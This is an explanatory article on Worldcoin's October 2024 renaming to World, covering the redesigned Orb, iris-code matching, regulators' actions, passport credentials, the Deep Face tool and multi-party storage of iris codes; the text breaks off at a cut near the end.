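# Worldcoin's October 2024 change to World: the new name, the new Orb and World Chain

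## What Worldcoin was and why it became World

World is an identity and cryptocurrency project that registers people by photographing their irises. It was called Worldcoin until 17 October 2024, when two of its founders, Alex Blania and Sam Altman, who also runs the AI company OpenAI, shortened the name at an event in San Francisco called "A New World". They also showed a new model of the Orb, the spherical camera that takes the photographs, and launched a blockchain called World Chain. The project still aimed to give everyone a way to prove online that they are human and have not signed up before, without revealing who they are.

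### Proof of personhood

Such evidence is usually called proof of personhood, though World prefers "proof of human". It establishes only that an account belongs to a living person who does not already have another one. Unlike a passport, it does not tie that person to a name.

Proving that each user is a different person is the hard part, and ordinary login tools can't do it. Fortune (2026) contrasted such proof with a passkey, a login key stored on a phone or laptop. A passkey shows that someone controls the device, but one person or machine could run thousands of accounts, each with a valid passkey. CAPTCHA puzzles have the same gap, since one person can solve many of them. Online polls, ticket sales and schemes that give money to each person all go wrong if one participant can pose as five hundred. Worldcoin's founders had a scheme for giving out money in mind from early on.

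### The company, the foundation and the token

Altman, Blania and Max Novendstern started the project in 2019 and launched it publicly on 24 July 2023. In their launch letter, *Introducing Worldcoin*, Blania and Altman (2023) hoped for wider economic opportunity, a reliable way to tell humans from AI online, global democratic processes and, eventually, an AI-funded basic income. People who registered would get a World ID, the credential that carries the proof of personhood, and, where the law allowed, some WLD, a digital currency "received simply for being human".

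Tools for Humanity, a for-profit company with Altman as chairman and Blania as chief executive, builds the Orb and runs World App, the phone wallet that holds the credential and the tokens. By October 2024 it had raised about $200 million, partly from the crypto funds of Bain Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, according to Axios' *Altman's new World* (2024). The World Foundation (then the Worldcoin Foundation) is a non-profit that the project created in 2022 to look after the protocol and the token. "Worldcoin" used to mean both the project and its token, but since the renaming it has meant only the token.

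In its press release for the event, World Network (2024) described Tools for Humanity as "governed entirely independently" of the foundation. That may accurately describe the two boards, but it doesn't show whether either organization depended on the other. Fortune (2023) reported that the company still maintained the project's development and was the only manufacturer of Orbs, which cost thousands of dollars each. Anyone could copy the designs, but nobody else was building Orbs, and people could not fully register without one.

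### How a person registers

1. The person installs World App and goes to an Orb.
2. The Orb photographs the face and both irises, and checks that it has a living person in front of it and not a printout or a screen.
3. Software turns the iris images into an iris code, a string of bits that records the texture of the iris.
4. The system compares the new code with the codes of everyone who registered earlier. Two pictures of the same eye are never quite identical, a complication that Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* mentions in an otherwise hostile account, so a search for an exact match would fail. The system looks instead at the share of bits that differ. Codes from two different eyes disagree on roughly half their bits, much as two runs of coin tosses would. Codes from one eye disagree on far fewer. A share below a set threshold counts as a repeat registration.
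5. If no earlier code comes that close, the person counts as Orb-verified and the World ID on the phone becomes valid.

A World ID is a secret number stored on the user's phone, and a public list holds a scrambled version of every registered person's secret. When an app requires proof of personhood, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In this case, it shows that the phone holds the secret behind some entry on the list, but not which entry. The phone also sends a number calculated from the secret and the app's own identifier. The same person always produces the same number for a given app, so the app can immediately detect an attempt to open a second account. The number is different for each app, so two companies cannot use it to discover that they share a customer.

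The company says the Orb sends the pictures to the user's phone in encrypted form and deletes its own copy. In 2026 Trevor Traina, the chief business officer of Tools for Humanity, objected even to the word "scan", telling Fortune that the device "takes a photo, which is then destroyed". But even if the pictures are deleted, some form of the iris codes made from them has to be kept for as long as the project wants to catch repeats, because step 4 needs them for comparison. Much of the privacy argument is about these stored codes, and one of the October announcements was a new way of splitting them among several parties.

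### Seven million people and a line of regulators

Just before the event, the project had Orb-verified nearly 7 million people, according to a World figure cited in The Verge's *Sam Altman’s eyeball-scanning crypto project has a new Orb* (2024). The count had been about 2 million at the launch fifteen months earlier. The next goal was 700 million "and beyond", as Crowdfund Insider's *AI and “Humanity” Focused Worldcoin Project Developers Announce Updates and Initiatives* reported in a preview. On stage, the founders said that a person was joining every two seconds, according to Kanana's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rebrands to World* (2024). That is about 43,000 people a day, or 16 million a year, and at that pace the remaining 693 million would take about 44 years.

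Opposition was older than the launch. When Altman first revealed the project on X, the whistleblower Edward Snowden posted "Don't catalogue eyeballs", as Fortune recalled in 2026. On the day of the launch itself EPIC (2023), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group in Washington, accused the project of "bribing the poorest and most vulnerable people" into giving up biometric data that they can never change. Regulators followed, and by October 2024 the main cases stood like this:

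- **Kenya** suspended registration in August 2023 over security, privacy and financial concerns. Its criminal investigators dropped their case in June 2024, and the project was free to resume.
- **Hong Kong's** privacy commissioner searched six of the project's premises in January 2024. In May the commissioner found that it had broken the territory's privacy ordinance and told it to stop operating there.
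- **Spain's** data protection agency ordered it on 6 March 2024 to stop collecting biometric data for up to three months and to block what it already had. The company asked a Madrid court to halt the order and lost.
- **Portugal's** authority issued a similar temporary order on 26 March 2024. It objected to the collection of data from minors, to poor information for users and to their inability to withdraw consent.
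- **South Korea** opened an investigation and then fined the project. The Taiwanese news site BlockTempo put the fine at 1.1 billion won, a little over $800,000, for illegally collecting and transferring the iris data of 30,000 people.

These cases do not amount to a general ban, since Kenya had let the project back in and the Spanish and Portuguese orders were meant to be temporary. But several investigations in the European Union were still open, according to Silicon UK's *Worldcoin Rebrands To World Network, Ramps Up Iris Scanning*, and the project's future in parts of Europe was uncertain. Better cryptography would not have been enough to resolve Portugal's complaints, because deleting the Orb's photograph afterwards does not make a child's consent more valid.

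### The event and the new name

World Network's press release contained five announcements:

1. A redesigned Orb has a faster Nvidia chip and 30% fewer parts.
2. World ID 3.0 lets people store passport data on their phones, and brings a tool against deepfakes called Deep Face along with the new method of splitting iris codes.
3. World App 3.0 runs "Mini Apps", small programs from outside developers that can make use of World ID and the wallet.
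4. World Chain, a blockchain that gives verified people's transactions priority, is open for use.
5. Worldcoin is now World Network, or World for short.

In a statement quoted by Silicon UK, the company explained that the name Worldcoin "no longer encapsulates the mission of the project", which was "to accelerate every human". The press release listed three pillars of the renamed project: World Chain, World ID and Worldcoin.

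World involved more cryptocurrency after 17 October than Worldcoin had before it, although Axios took the event as a turn away from the project's cryptocurrency roots and the company clearly wanted people to see it that way. One of World's three pillars is the token and another is a blockchain. On the same day, the project added 50 million WLD to its grants for developers, according to Biometric Update's *‘We need more Orbs. Lots more Orbs’*. That was worth around $107 million at that day's price. The foundation also began letting holders of a verified passport claim the token before visiting an Orb, in countries that allowed it.

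The project's priorities did change. In 2023 the founders had offered an identity and a currency side by side, with an AI-funded basic income as a later possibility. The 2024 press release put the currency last among the pillars and left out basic income, though the keynote kept a softer version of the idea. The Tape Drive's *Worldcoin*, a blogger's account of the keynote, lists spreading the benefits of AI to everyone as one of four principles and shared ownership of the network through WLD as another. The commercial plan had also shifted toward identity. Axios reported that World meant to become the best answer to the identity problem first and find ways to make money afterwards, for instance from services inside its app. One demonstration was a polling app in which every respondent is certain to be a different person. The word "coin" was an awkward fit for such a business, especially in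 the United States, where people could get a World ID but not the token, although the company did not list this among its reasons for the new name.

Traders' first response is hard to establish because reports of WLD's price movements differ. Danny Nelson of the news site CoinDesk, who was at the event, reported in *Sam Altman's Eye-Scanning Orbs Can Now be Summoned 'Like a Pizza'* that WLD fell about 5% after the presentation. A day later, Qureshi (2024) reported in *World Network Launches Ethereum Layer 2 'World Chain'* that it was up 12% over 24 hours, at $2.38. BeInCrypto reported a rise of 3.9% after the event and a fall of 3.61% over 24 hours, at $2.17.

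These figures can all be true because each percentage starts from a different moment. Kanana gives $2.14 as the price after the 5% drop, which puts the price before the talk at about $2.25. BeInCrypto's figures also imply a price of about $2.25 a day earlier, and its 3.9% rise looks like the first part of a recovery from the dip. Qureshi's 12% is measured from about $2.13, close to the low. From before the talk to the following day, the token gained roughly 6%, which means little for so volatile an asset. The longer record is more informative. WLD was 80% below its March 2024 peak of $11.74 and not far from the "little over $2" that Roberts (2023) reported in *What is Worldcoin?* for its first week of trading.

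### Humans, AI and the man selling both

Bloomberg Law's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin Gets a New Name, and New Hardware* (2024) reported that the company's statement that day called "How will humans & AI coexist?" a new existential question. Altman spoke on stage of an "anonymous human layer for the internet", where people and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf) could deal with one another. The launch letter had already promised to distinguish humans from AI, but the company gave the idea more prominence in 2024.

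OpenAI makes some of the tools that fill the internet with convincing fakes, so Altman was offering a remedy for a problem that his other company helps to cause. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman’s Creepy Worldcoin Project Is Now Just Called ‘World’* made almost the same criticism. OpenAI and Worldcoin were separate ventures, but in 2023 OpenAI hosted Blania at its own forum for a talk about Worldcoin.

When someone raised this with Altman at the event, Axios reported, he said he did not see it as "creating a problem over here and solving it over there". He said the idea that people would need a way to authenticate personhood had come up early, and that it would matter for many reasons, "of which AI and our version of AI are only one".

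Altman is right about the need. One person with a thousand accounts can ruin a poll or buy up the tickets to a concert without using a language model. But if AI is only one reason among many, it is odd that the company introduced itself that day with an existential question about AI. Altman declined to see the two businesses as a pair, but he did not deny that OpenAI adds to the problem. That leaves him with a conflict of interest, which is a good reason to check his forecasts of demand against someone else's, though it has no bearing on whether the Orb works.

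The Verge wrote that the new Orb was "designed to solve a problem that does not currently exist". But Blania told Axios that governments' attitudes had changed "quite drastically" over the previous year. He said they had at first asked him what he was doing and told him that nobody needed such data, but Taiwan and Malaysia were now working with World on digital identity.

Neither account is completely right. Bots and deepfakes existed in October 2024, and Axios, though not enthusiastic about the project, called proving one's humanity a real and growing issue that same week. The Verge could have better defended a narrower claim, that hardly any large service was yet asking its users for the kind of proof an Orb provides. Blania had a product to sell, and although two governments were friendly to the project, authorities in Spain, Portugal, Hong Kong and South Korea had all acted against it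 within the same year.

Later events favour Blania's view that proof of personhood is needed, though not necessarily through the Orb. Divya Siddarth, founder of the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, told TIME's *The Orb Will See You Now* in 2025 that "something in this direction is necessary", while the magazine noted open questions about the company's structure and its tie to an unstable token. By the following spring, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), Zoom planned to use World ID against impersonation on video calls, DocuSign was testing it for signatures, and Tinder was extending a Japanese pilot to the United States. But each company decides which level of verification to require, so one that wants proof of personhood may not require an Orb scan. A service that insists on an iris photograph loses every user who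 has no Orb within reach, and in October 2024 nearly everyone was in that position.

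## The redesigned Orb and the plan to spread it

The new Orb was the company's answer to that shortage. The company's engineers call the new model Diamond and the previous one Pearl. The device shown on stage in October 2024 was still months from release. The timeline on Tools for Humanity's product page puts the first Diamond prototype in 2024 and the U.S. release in 2025.

### Inside a scan

The company built a new machine, although using the phone cameras that billions of people already carry would have been much quicker. WorldDAO's *The Orb*, a copy of the hardware chapter of the project's white paper, explains why. Someone who wants to unlock a stolen phone has to look like its owner, but someone who wants a second World ID only has to look different from everyone already registered, so any convincing fake eye will do. Phone cameras also capture too little detail in the iris, particularly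 in brown eyes, which reflect little visible light.

According to Tools for Humanity's hardware documentation for Diamond, a wide-angle camera photographs the face by the light of white LEDs, and software finds the eyes in that picture. A second camera, with a much narrower field of view, photographs the iris. It sits to one side and views the eye in a mirror, the golden "window" on the front of the Orb. Two small motors turn the mirror until the eye is in view, and a liquid lens, which focuses by changing shape, sharpens the image. Before the company added steering to an early Orb, each eye had to be inside a space of 20 by 10 by 5 millimetres, according to WorldDAO. The eye camera has only 1.8 megapixels, far fewer than a phone's, but they all cover a small area around the eye.

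Infrared LEDs light the eye at two wavelengths, 850 and 940 nanometres, because some features of an iris show up better at one than the other. Infrared also causes fewer glaring reflections than visible light. A third motor turns a polarizing filter so the camera can photograph the iris in two orientations of polarized light and pick out more of its structure.

Other sensors check for fakes, such as a printed photograph, which is flat, or a screen, which does not give off heat in the pattern of a face. A thermal camera records the heat of the face, and a depth camera measures its shape by timing how long infrared light takes to come back.

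The Orb's neural networks run on a Jetson Orin NX, a small NVIDIA computer module that also encrypts the images. A separate security chip signs the registration data with a secret key, which is World's evidence that the data came from a real Orb. A dedicated microcontroller with its own backup battery monitors the Orb for intrusion and erases the keys if it detects any. *Jonny review #1* (Strobel, 2025), a company engineer's comments on a draft of the documentation, explains that if this battery ran flat or someone removed it, the keys would be lost and the Orb would stop working.

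Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* still describes iris scanning as vulnerable to simple tricks, citing hackers who fooled a Samsung phone with a photograph of an eye and a contact lens on top. The white paper uses a similar Samsung hack to make the opposite point, that phones lack the sensors to catch such a fake. The trick is weak evidence against a full-sized Orb, which also checks heat and depth. It would be better evidence against a smaller device without some of those sensors.

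### Nearly five times the AI performance

In its press release, World (2024) said the new Orb had "nearly five times the AI performance" of the old one. Biometric Update reported that it could verify people five times faster, a different and much stronger claim.

The "nearly 5x" figure comes from the chips. Pearl ran on an earlier NVIDIA module, the Jetson Xavier NX, according to WorldDAO. NVIDIA rates that module at up to 21 trillion operations per second and the Orin NX at up to 100 trillion, which is 4.8 times as many. World's blog post, quoted in Gizmodo's *Nvidia's New $250 Jetson Computer Lets Hobbyists Play Around With AI Locally* (2024), also attributed the "nearly 5x" to the Jetson module.

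Such ratings are upper limits. When NVIDIA ran the same computer vision models on both modules, the Orin NX was 2.1 times as fast on average, and the company expected better software to raise that to about 3.1. The Orin NX can also save time by skipping zeros in a neural network, but only in networks that suit the technique.

A scan also includes steps that a faster chip can't speed up, such as a person holding still, a mirror turning and data travelling to a server. *Sam Altman's Worldcoin Orb, or how to design for dystopia* (Domus, 2023), a first-hand account of the old Orb at work in New York, put the whole process at about a minute. If half of that minute was computing, a chip 2.1 times as fast would cut the scan to about 44 seconds, and even an infinitely fast chip could not cut it below 30. For the chip alone to bring a scan down to 12 seconds, computing would have to account for nearly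 the whole minute, and the chip would have to reach its full rated advantage.

Tools for Humanity now lists 157 trillion operations per second for what appears to be the same module with a higher power limit. By the press release's method, this raises the new Orb's performance from nearly five times the old one's to seven and a half times.

The manufacturing claims are harder to test because the company gave no starting figures. Along with the 30% cut in parts, it promised assembly at twice the speed and triple the production capacity, according to Biometric Update. The published designs are consistent with a simpler machine. Diamond has infrared LEDs at two wavelengths, down from three in Pearl, and replaces Pearl's internal solid-state drive with a removable SD card.

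### What the SD card can prove

World presented that card as a feature "for full auditability". The card can hold a copy of the Orb's operating system, so an inspector can remove it, read it on an ordinary computer and compare the copy with a version built from the published code. A mismatch would be a sign that somebody had changed the software. With the old Orb, an inspector had to open the case to reach the drive, which risked setting off the tamper detection.

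A match would prove less than the word "full" implies. An exact comparison needs the complete code, but the project removed some fraud checks from the version it published in March 2024, according to Blockworks' *Worldcoin continues gradual open sourcing by sharing Orb core code*. Some sensors also depend on their manufacturers' proprietary software, according to the notes to Worldcoin's *orb core*, the main program. An inspector could instead compare the card with an official copy from World. That would show whether this Orb runs the same software as the others, but the inspector would still have to trust World about what the software does.

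The card also leaves out the software on the Orb's other chips. The project published the firmware for the microcontrollers but withheld the code for the security microcontroller, which erases the keys. It has since become more open about the hardware. The Worldcoin Foundation's files for Pearl omitted the circuit boards and sensors of the tamper detection system, whereas the Diamond documentation names the main security chips and explains what they do. Anyone can now view Diamond's circuit diagrams in a browser without buying special software, according to Allspice (2026), the company that hosts them. But the diagrams don't replace the missing code, and Tools for Humanity claims only that "much of the Orb is open-source".

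There are decent reasons to keep the details of an alarm private, and outside experts have seen some of what the public cannot. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the Orb and found 12 vulnerabilities, one of them severe, according to CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin Foundation makes ORB software open-source*. The project fixed the severe one, and the auditors broadly supported its account of how the Orb handles personal data. But the audit was in early 2024, before Diamond existed as a product.

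Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, had a concern that even complete code would not have resolved. In an essay at the time of Worldcoin's launch in July 2023, he argued that outsiders cannot verify that the maker built an Orb correctly and left no backdoor in it. The maker could therefore create as many fake people as it liked, however good the software. Still, Fortune (2023) summed up his verdict on the project as a worthy attempt at a very difficult problem. Fortune also listed hardware risks, including a corrupt insider who modifies an Orb to record personal information and criminals who build counterfeits.

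The SD card does not resolve Buterin's concern, because World accepts a registration if it is signed with a recognized Orb key. Whoever sets up the keys could add one for an Orb that does not exist and use it to sign up thousands of invented people, and there would be no card to inspect. WorldDAO's copy of the white paper describes a possible remedy, in which firms that set up keys would put down a deposit and lose it if fraudulent keys were discovered, for example when inspectors visited the places where the Orbs should be. As long as one company makes all the Orbs, its own deposit would be at risk, so the inspectors would need to be independent of it. Biometric Update reported that the company was aiming for "truly decentralized manufacturing", which would at least limit the damage that any one maker could do.

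### A thousand more Orbs, or a thousand times more

Rich Heley, the company's chief device officer, told the audience that the company needed many more Orbs, but reports differ on how many. Nelson quoted him as saying "on the order of 1,000 more orbs", while The Verge quoted "a thousand times more Orbs than we have today". A foundation spokesperson told Blockworks that about 2,000 Orbs existed in March 2024. From that base, Nelson's wording would mean a total of about 3,000 and The Verge's about 2 million.

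The Verge's version is much more likely, because Heley spoke of providing "access to every human". Each Orb would have to serve about 2.7 million people if there were 3,000 Orbs, compared with about 4,000 people if there were 2 million. The founders' figure of one new person every two seconds is about 22 people a day for each of the 2,000 Orbs. At that rate, 2 million Orbs could register everyone on Earth in about six months, while 3,000 would need nearly 340 years.

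At a minute each, 22 scans take 22 minutes. Even if half the Orbs were out of service, the rest were busy for less than an hour a day, so a faster scan would have added little to the total number of scans. World needed to bring more people to its Orbs, either by putting the Orbs in better places or by giving people a better reason to visit.

At NVIDIA's bulk launch price of $599 each, the Jetson modules alone for two million Orbs would cost about $1.2 billion, six times what the company had raised by then. The company's earlier production forecast had been far too high. Blania told CoinDesk (2021) that a partner's plant in Germany would make about 50,000 Orbs a year, starting with 4,000 a month from November 2021. At that pace there would have been more than 100,000 by March 2024. Even at triple the planned output, a factory would take 13 years to make two million.

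The company had four ways of bringing Orbs closer to people:

- **Flagship sites** in Buenos Aires and Mexico City would have circular rooms full of Orbs and a guided registration.
- **Self-serve Orbs** would stand in shops and cafés.
- **Home delivery** would let people summon an Orb through an app, "much like a pizza", and World had a partnership with the South American delivery company Rappi.
- **Community operators** would buy or rent an Orb and register their neighbours.

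It also planned to bring the Orb to more countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Australia and Morocco.

The plan for community operators makes Buterin's objection more pressing. World's *Community Operator* page offers them WLD for each new person they register, which would give them a financial reason to register people who do not exist. They would also have plenty of time alone with an Orb. The main obstacles would be the Orb's fraud checks and tamper detection, the parts outsiders are least able to inspect.

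### What became of the plan

According to Biometric Update, the company declared at the event, "Everyone in the place gets an Orb!" On its page for community operators, World asked for a refundable $100 deposit and estimated that Orbs would not start shipping until October 2025, a year after the announcement.

The US launch came first, on 30 April 2025. Americans could now claim WLD as well as a World ID, and Weiss (2025) listed Atlanta and Austin among the first cities. Windows Central's *Meet the Orb* reported that a new registrant received about $42 in cryptocurrency and that the company aimed for 7,500 stations and up to 50 million people by the end of the year. The company also announced the Orb Mini, a handheld version. Forrester expected a personal Orb in 2026, but Tools for Humanity's product page still describes the Mini as in development.

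It is unclear whether Rappi ever brought an Orb to anyone's door. In *How to save the internet*, Birchall (2026) reports that there were Orbs in high streets and shopping centres in European cities, including some in Britain and Germany.

The number of Orb-verified people more than doubled in the year after the event, but growth then slowed sharply. Two of the counts below come from Eightco (2025), a company that had invested in WLD and had good reason to publicize growth.

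| Date | Orb-verified people | Average per day since the previous count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2024 | Nearly 7 million | – | The Verge |
| About 8 September 2025 | 15 million | About 25,000 | Eightco |
| 29 September 2025 | 16.9 million | About 90,000 | Eightco |
| 1 June 2026 | Nearly 18 million | At most 4,500 | Birchall |

The jump in September 2025 looks odd. Eightco may have started from an old figure, in which case the increase took longer than three weeks. That would not explain why growth then slowed to about a million people in eight months.

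At a January staff meeting, Blania set goals of 30 million people by the end of the quarter and 100 million by the end of the year, according to Particle News' *Tools for Humanity CEO pushes mission-only culture as Orb targets lag*, a summary of Business Insider's reporting. In June 2026, World was still 12 million people short of the first goal. Blania also wanted to deploy 3,000 more Orbs. The current total is uncertain, but an increase of that size suggests a fleet in the thousands rather than close to 2 million.

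Coinspeaker's *Worldcoin Aims for 1 Billion Human Users with New Updates* reported that the target at the 2024 event was a billion users. By June 2026, World had verified less than 2% of that number. Verifying the rest would take about 145 years at its average pace since the event, or about 600 years at its pace since September 2025.

Regulators' later orders to stop scanning may explain part of the slowdown. But Axios wrote in April 2026 that World had struggled to convince everyday internet users to sign up, and the old Orbs' many idle hours suggest that this problem began before the new Orb arrived. More Orbs can help people who would register if one were nearby, but do little for those who don't yet see a reason to have a World ID.

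## Passport credentials, Deep Face and the new storage of iris codes

World ID 3.0 let people with no Orb nearby start with a passport. For people who saw no use for a World ID, the company added a way to use it on video calls to prove that they were not a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. The release also changed how the project stores iris codes, and this change mattered most to regulators.

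### What a passport proves

A modern passport contains a chip that a phone can read at close range. The chip holds the details printed in the passport and a digital signature from the issuing country, which lets software detect changes to those details. World App reads the chip and stores the information only on the phone, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Credentials Extends Coverage to Latin America, Southeast Asian Countries*. If a dating app needs to know that a user is over 18, the phone can send a zero-knowledge proof of that fact without revealing the user's name or date of birth. The phone can prove nationality in the same way. World called its age check "a new approach" in 2025, but Biometric Update's *World positions World App as a ZKP-based age verification solution* pointed out that other companies made much the same promise about their tools.

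At the October 2024 event, World presented the passport feature as a beta for a few countries. Biometric Update's *World ID keeps growing with passport credential option* reported that the pilot began that December in Chile, Colombia, Malaysia and South Korea. The feature offered World a way to reach more people, since it had only about 2,000 Orbs and estimated that 1.2 billion people hold passports.

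Adrian Ludwig, the company's chief information security officer, acknowledged to the audience that without an Orb scan, "we just know they're a thing that has a passport". Nelson reported that Ludwig later said the passport route included extra checks against deepfakes.

A genuine passport chip does not show who is holding the phone, so somebody could scan a stolen or borrowed passport. Comparing a live face with the passport photograph would make that harder, but it would not stop one person from using two genuine passports. People with two nationalities can hold a passport from each country, and a dishonest government could issue as many as it liked. An iris comparison would catch the repeat, because the person has the same eyes each time.

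An iris scan doesn't show a person's age or nationality. A dating app that must keep out children therefore needs the passport credential, while an online vote needs the Orb.

### Deep Face

Most deepfake detectors look for flaws in the picture, which become fewer as fakes improve. Tawanda Mahere, a World product manager, said these detectors generally rely on pixel-level analysis, according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*. Deep Face instead compares the face on the call with a photograph that the Orb took when the person registered. The Orb signs the photograph and the user's phone stores it, so an impostor cannot simply substitute another face.

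The current version of Deep Face for Zoom compares the Orb's picture of a person's face with a live selfie taken in the World ID app and with frames from the Zoom video (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). If all three match, everyone on the call sees a "Human" badge on the person's video, including people who have never used World. The tool compares pictures of faces, although The Next Web (2026) wrote that it uses an "iris-scanned biometric profile".

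Only people who have been to an Orb have such a photograph, so Deep Face cannot verify anyone else, including people who joined with a passport. A badge is good evidence about the caller who has it, but a missing badge means very little because nearly all honest callers lack one too.

World often cites a fraud from early 2024, in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call on which every other participant was a deepfake. Deep Face could have prevented the transfer only if the real colleagues had been scanned by an Orb and the firm had told its staff to refuse payment instructions from anyone without a badge.

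World said that Deep Face would work with FaceTime, WhatsApp and Zoom. Some reports of the 2024 event described these services as World's partners for the tool, but World had no such deals with them. All the partners named in its press release were for World Chain. For Deep Face, World offered a software kit that developers could build into their own products.

Zoom became a real partner in April 2026. Hosts can set up a waiting room that admits only people who pass the check, and participants can ask someone to verify during a call. According to *World launches World ID suite for banks* (Abrams, 2026), Zoom began with a limited beta and opened the feature to its business customers on 18 October 2026, two years and a day after the San Francisco event.

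Torpey reports that a single check keeps the badge on a Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and that employers can extend this to 30 days. Extending it weakens the protection, because a check the account's owner passed three weeks ago is poor evidence about the face on the screen today. It would be wiser to ask for a new check before a large payment.

### How to compare codes that nobody can read

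World calls its new storage method AMPC, short for anonymized multi-party computation, although the name appears as "Advanced Multiparty Computation" in the World Network press release. It is meant to check each new person against everyone already registered without any one organization holding a readable iris code.

The method starts with secret sharing. Suppose an iris code has only four bits, 1 0 1 1, and is split between two parties, A and B. For each bit, the software gives A a random digit and gives B the digit that makes the last digit of their sum equal the bit. The first bit is 1, so if A gets 7, B must get 4, because 7 + 4 = 11. Either party's digits look random on their own, but anyone with both sets can add them and recover the code.

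Now a new person arrives with the code 1 1 0 1, which differs from the stored one in two places. There is a way to count the differences without looking at the stored bits one by one:

differing bits = ones in the stored code + ones in the new code − 2 × places where both have a one

Here that is 3 + 3 − 2 × 2 = 2. The formula is useful because A and B can each work out their part by adding up their own digits.

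| | Digits | Total | Total where the new code has a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored code | 1 0 1 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Party A | 7 2 4 9 | 22 | 18 |
| Party B | 4 8 7 2 | 21 | 14 |

Adding the parties' totals gives 43 and 32. Dropping the tens leaves 3 and 2, the two numbers the formula needs, and neither party has shown the other its digits.

The project had already introduced a system much like this one in May 2024. According to the Bavarian data protection authority's decision (BayLDA, 2025), two affiliated companies held the shares of the iris codes, and both still received each new person's code in readable form during registration.

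A three-party design in *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) removes that weakness. The Orb splits the new code before sending it, so no party ever sees it whole. The real codes have 12,800 bits, and the arithmetic drops multiples of 65,536 instead of tens. Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder than adding them and normally requires the parties to exchange a lot of data. The design uses a form of sharing that lets the parties multiply and add up all 12,800 pairs of bits while exchanging about as much data as they would for a single multiplication. The parties then test the result against the threshold while it is still split. They can also combine the answers for the whole database into one yes or no, which hides which entry matched.

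The system needs a lot of computing power because it checks both eyes, each at 31 slightly different rotations, which means 62 comparisons between every newcomer and each stored code. In the researchers' test, each party had eight NVIDIA H100 chips, and together the parties checked 32 people against 4.2 million codes in 1.94 seconds. This rate of about 16 people per second was about 33 times the rate at which the founders said people were joining. The margin shrinks as the database grows, because each newcomer has to be compared with more codes.

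The privacy guarantee depends on who holds the shares. In this design, any two of the three parties could combine their shares and rebuild the codes. The researchers assume that a majority of the parties are honest and that all three follow the prescribed steps. Two of the five researchers worked for the Worldcoin Foundation, which also helped fund the work. Anyone can check the mathematics, so these ties are no reason to doubt it, but checking it can't establish whether the parties are independent of each other.

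World has improved on this point. The first two holders of the shares were Tools for Humanity's German subsidiary and Worldcoin Europe, a subsidiary of the foundation. By May 2025 the operators were the blockchain engineering company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025). The University of Zurich's Blockchain Center had also promised to help. Two universities are much less likely to conspire than two companies working on the same project. Still, Bloemen and colleagues planned to run all three parties on Amazon's cloud. If the operators still do so, Amazon has all the shares on its machines.

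### Are the split codes anonymous?

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, does not cover anonymous data, so it gives nobody a right to have such data deleted. From 2 April 2024, the foundation let people delete their iris codes, but it withdrew the option on 8 May as it brought in the split system. On 23 October, six days after the San Francisco event, it told the Bavarian authority that the shares were not personal data and that it therefore had no duty to delete them.

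BayLDA rejected that argument in December 2024. It found that splitting the codes was "at most" pseudonymisation, which means that the data no longer point to a person unless someone adds information kept elsewhere. The GDPR still covers data of that kind. The authority gave several reasons:

- The foundation could instruct both companies to merge their shares. Their contracts penalized merging, but the foundation could change the instructions or waive the penalty.
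- Both companies kept their shares with Amazon, which made it a single point of failure and an attractive target for hackers.
- The whole purpose of the shares was to recognize a person who had registered before, and the system did so every day.

The new operators may resolve the first objection. BayLDA said the result might be different if an independent third party processed some of the shares on its own authority, though it did not assess the three-party system. But the universities might still be acting on the foundation's instructions, in which case their independence would matter less.

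The last objection is the strongest because it applies no matter how many parties hold the shares. Secret sharing improves security by stopping any one party from reading a code, but the system as a whole can still pick out the code's owner, so the term "anonymized" overstates the privacy it provides.

The authority was less convincing when it argued that someone could make a matching iris code from good photographs found online. The foundation replied that ordinary pictures lack the Orb's detail and infrared light, which is at least true of most photographs of brown eyes. The decision does not depend on this argument, because it treats an iris code as personal data even without a name attached.

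The order reprimanded the foundation for storing iris codes in plain text until May 2024. It also required the foundation to delete codes and shares collected through its European business up to 13 December 2024, obtain explicit consent for storing and comparing new ones, and let people have their data erased. The foundation would have to pay €50,000 for each failure to meet one of these requirements and €5,000 for each failure to report back to the authority. The deadlines don't start until the decision becomes final, and the company immediately said it would appeal, according to BayLDA's *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024). It had filed the appeal by July 2025, when it also paused its German operations to update its Orbs, as Biometric Update's *World pauses German operations for Orb update amid regulatory faceoff* reported. It is unclear whether a court has ruled since.

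World has a serious objection to deletion. Someone banned from a website could erase their iris code, register again and return with a new World ID, because World cannot recognize a person whose data it has completely deleted. The Bavarian order puts the right to be forgotten first, even though this lets some people register twice.

Authorities elsewhere have focused more on why people agreed to the scan. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete the biometric data it had collected there because it had used WLD to induce consent, according to Torpey. Indonesia suspended the project the same month. In October 2025 the Philippine privacy commission ordered it to stop, after concluding that the tokens were an "undue influence" that invalidated users' consent. It is unclear whether any of these measures has been lifted.

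AMPC does not protect World against such findings, because the problem arises before the Orb takes a picture. World could stop paying people, but it would then need another way to persuade them to visit an Orb.

### From Mini Apps to an Orb at the office

World App 3.0 was an early attempt to give people other reasons to join. The company wanted Mini Apps to turn World App into a "Super App" that people would open for many purposes, and it also added a payment feature called World Pay in some countries. But Mini Apps run inside World App, so they mostly reach people who have already joined.

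In April 2026 the company launched a separate World ID app in public beta and published its protocol as open source so that any app could build in the World ID check. Crowdfund Insider reported that users could now recover a lost account and replace their secret keys. The upgrade also introduced single-use identifying numbers, which should make it harder for an app to link a person's repeated visits.

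People could now verify with a selfie, a government document or an Orb scan. The selfie makes joining much easier, but it is a weaker defence against people who register twice because faces are less distinctive than irises. Two services that both accept World ID can therefore have quite different grounds for believing that their users are distinct people.

The partners wanted different things from it too:

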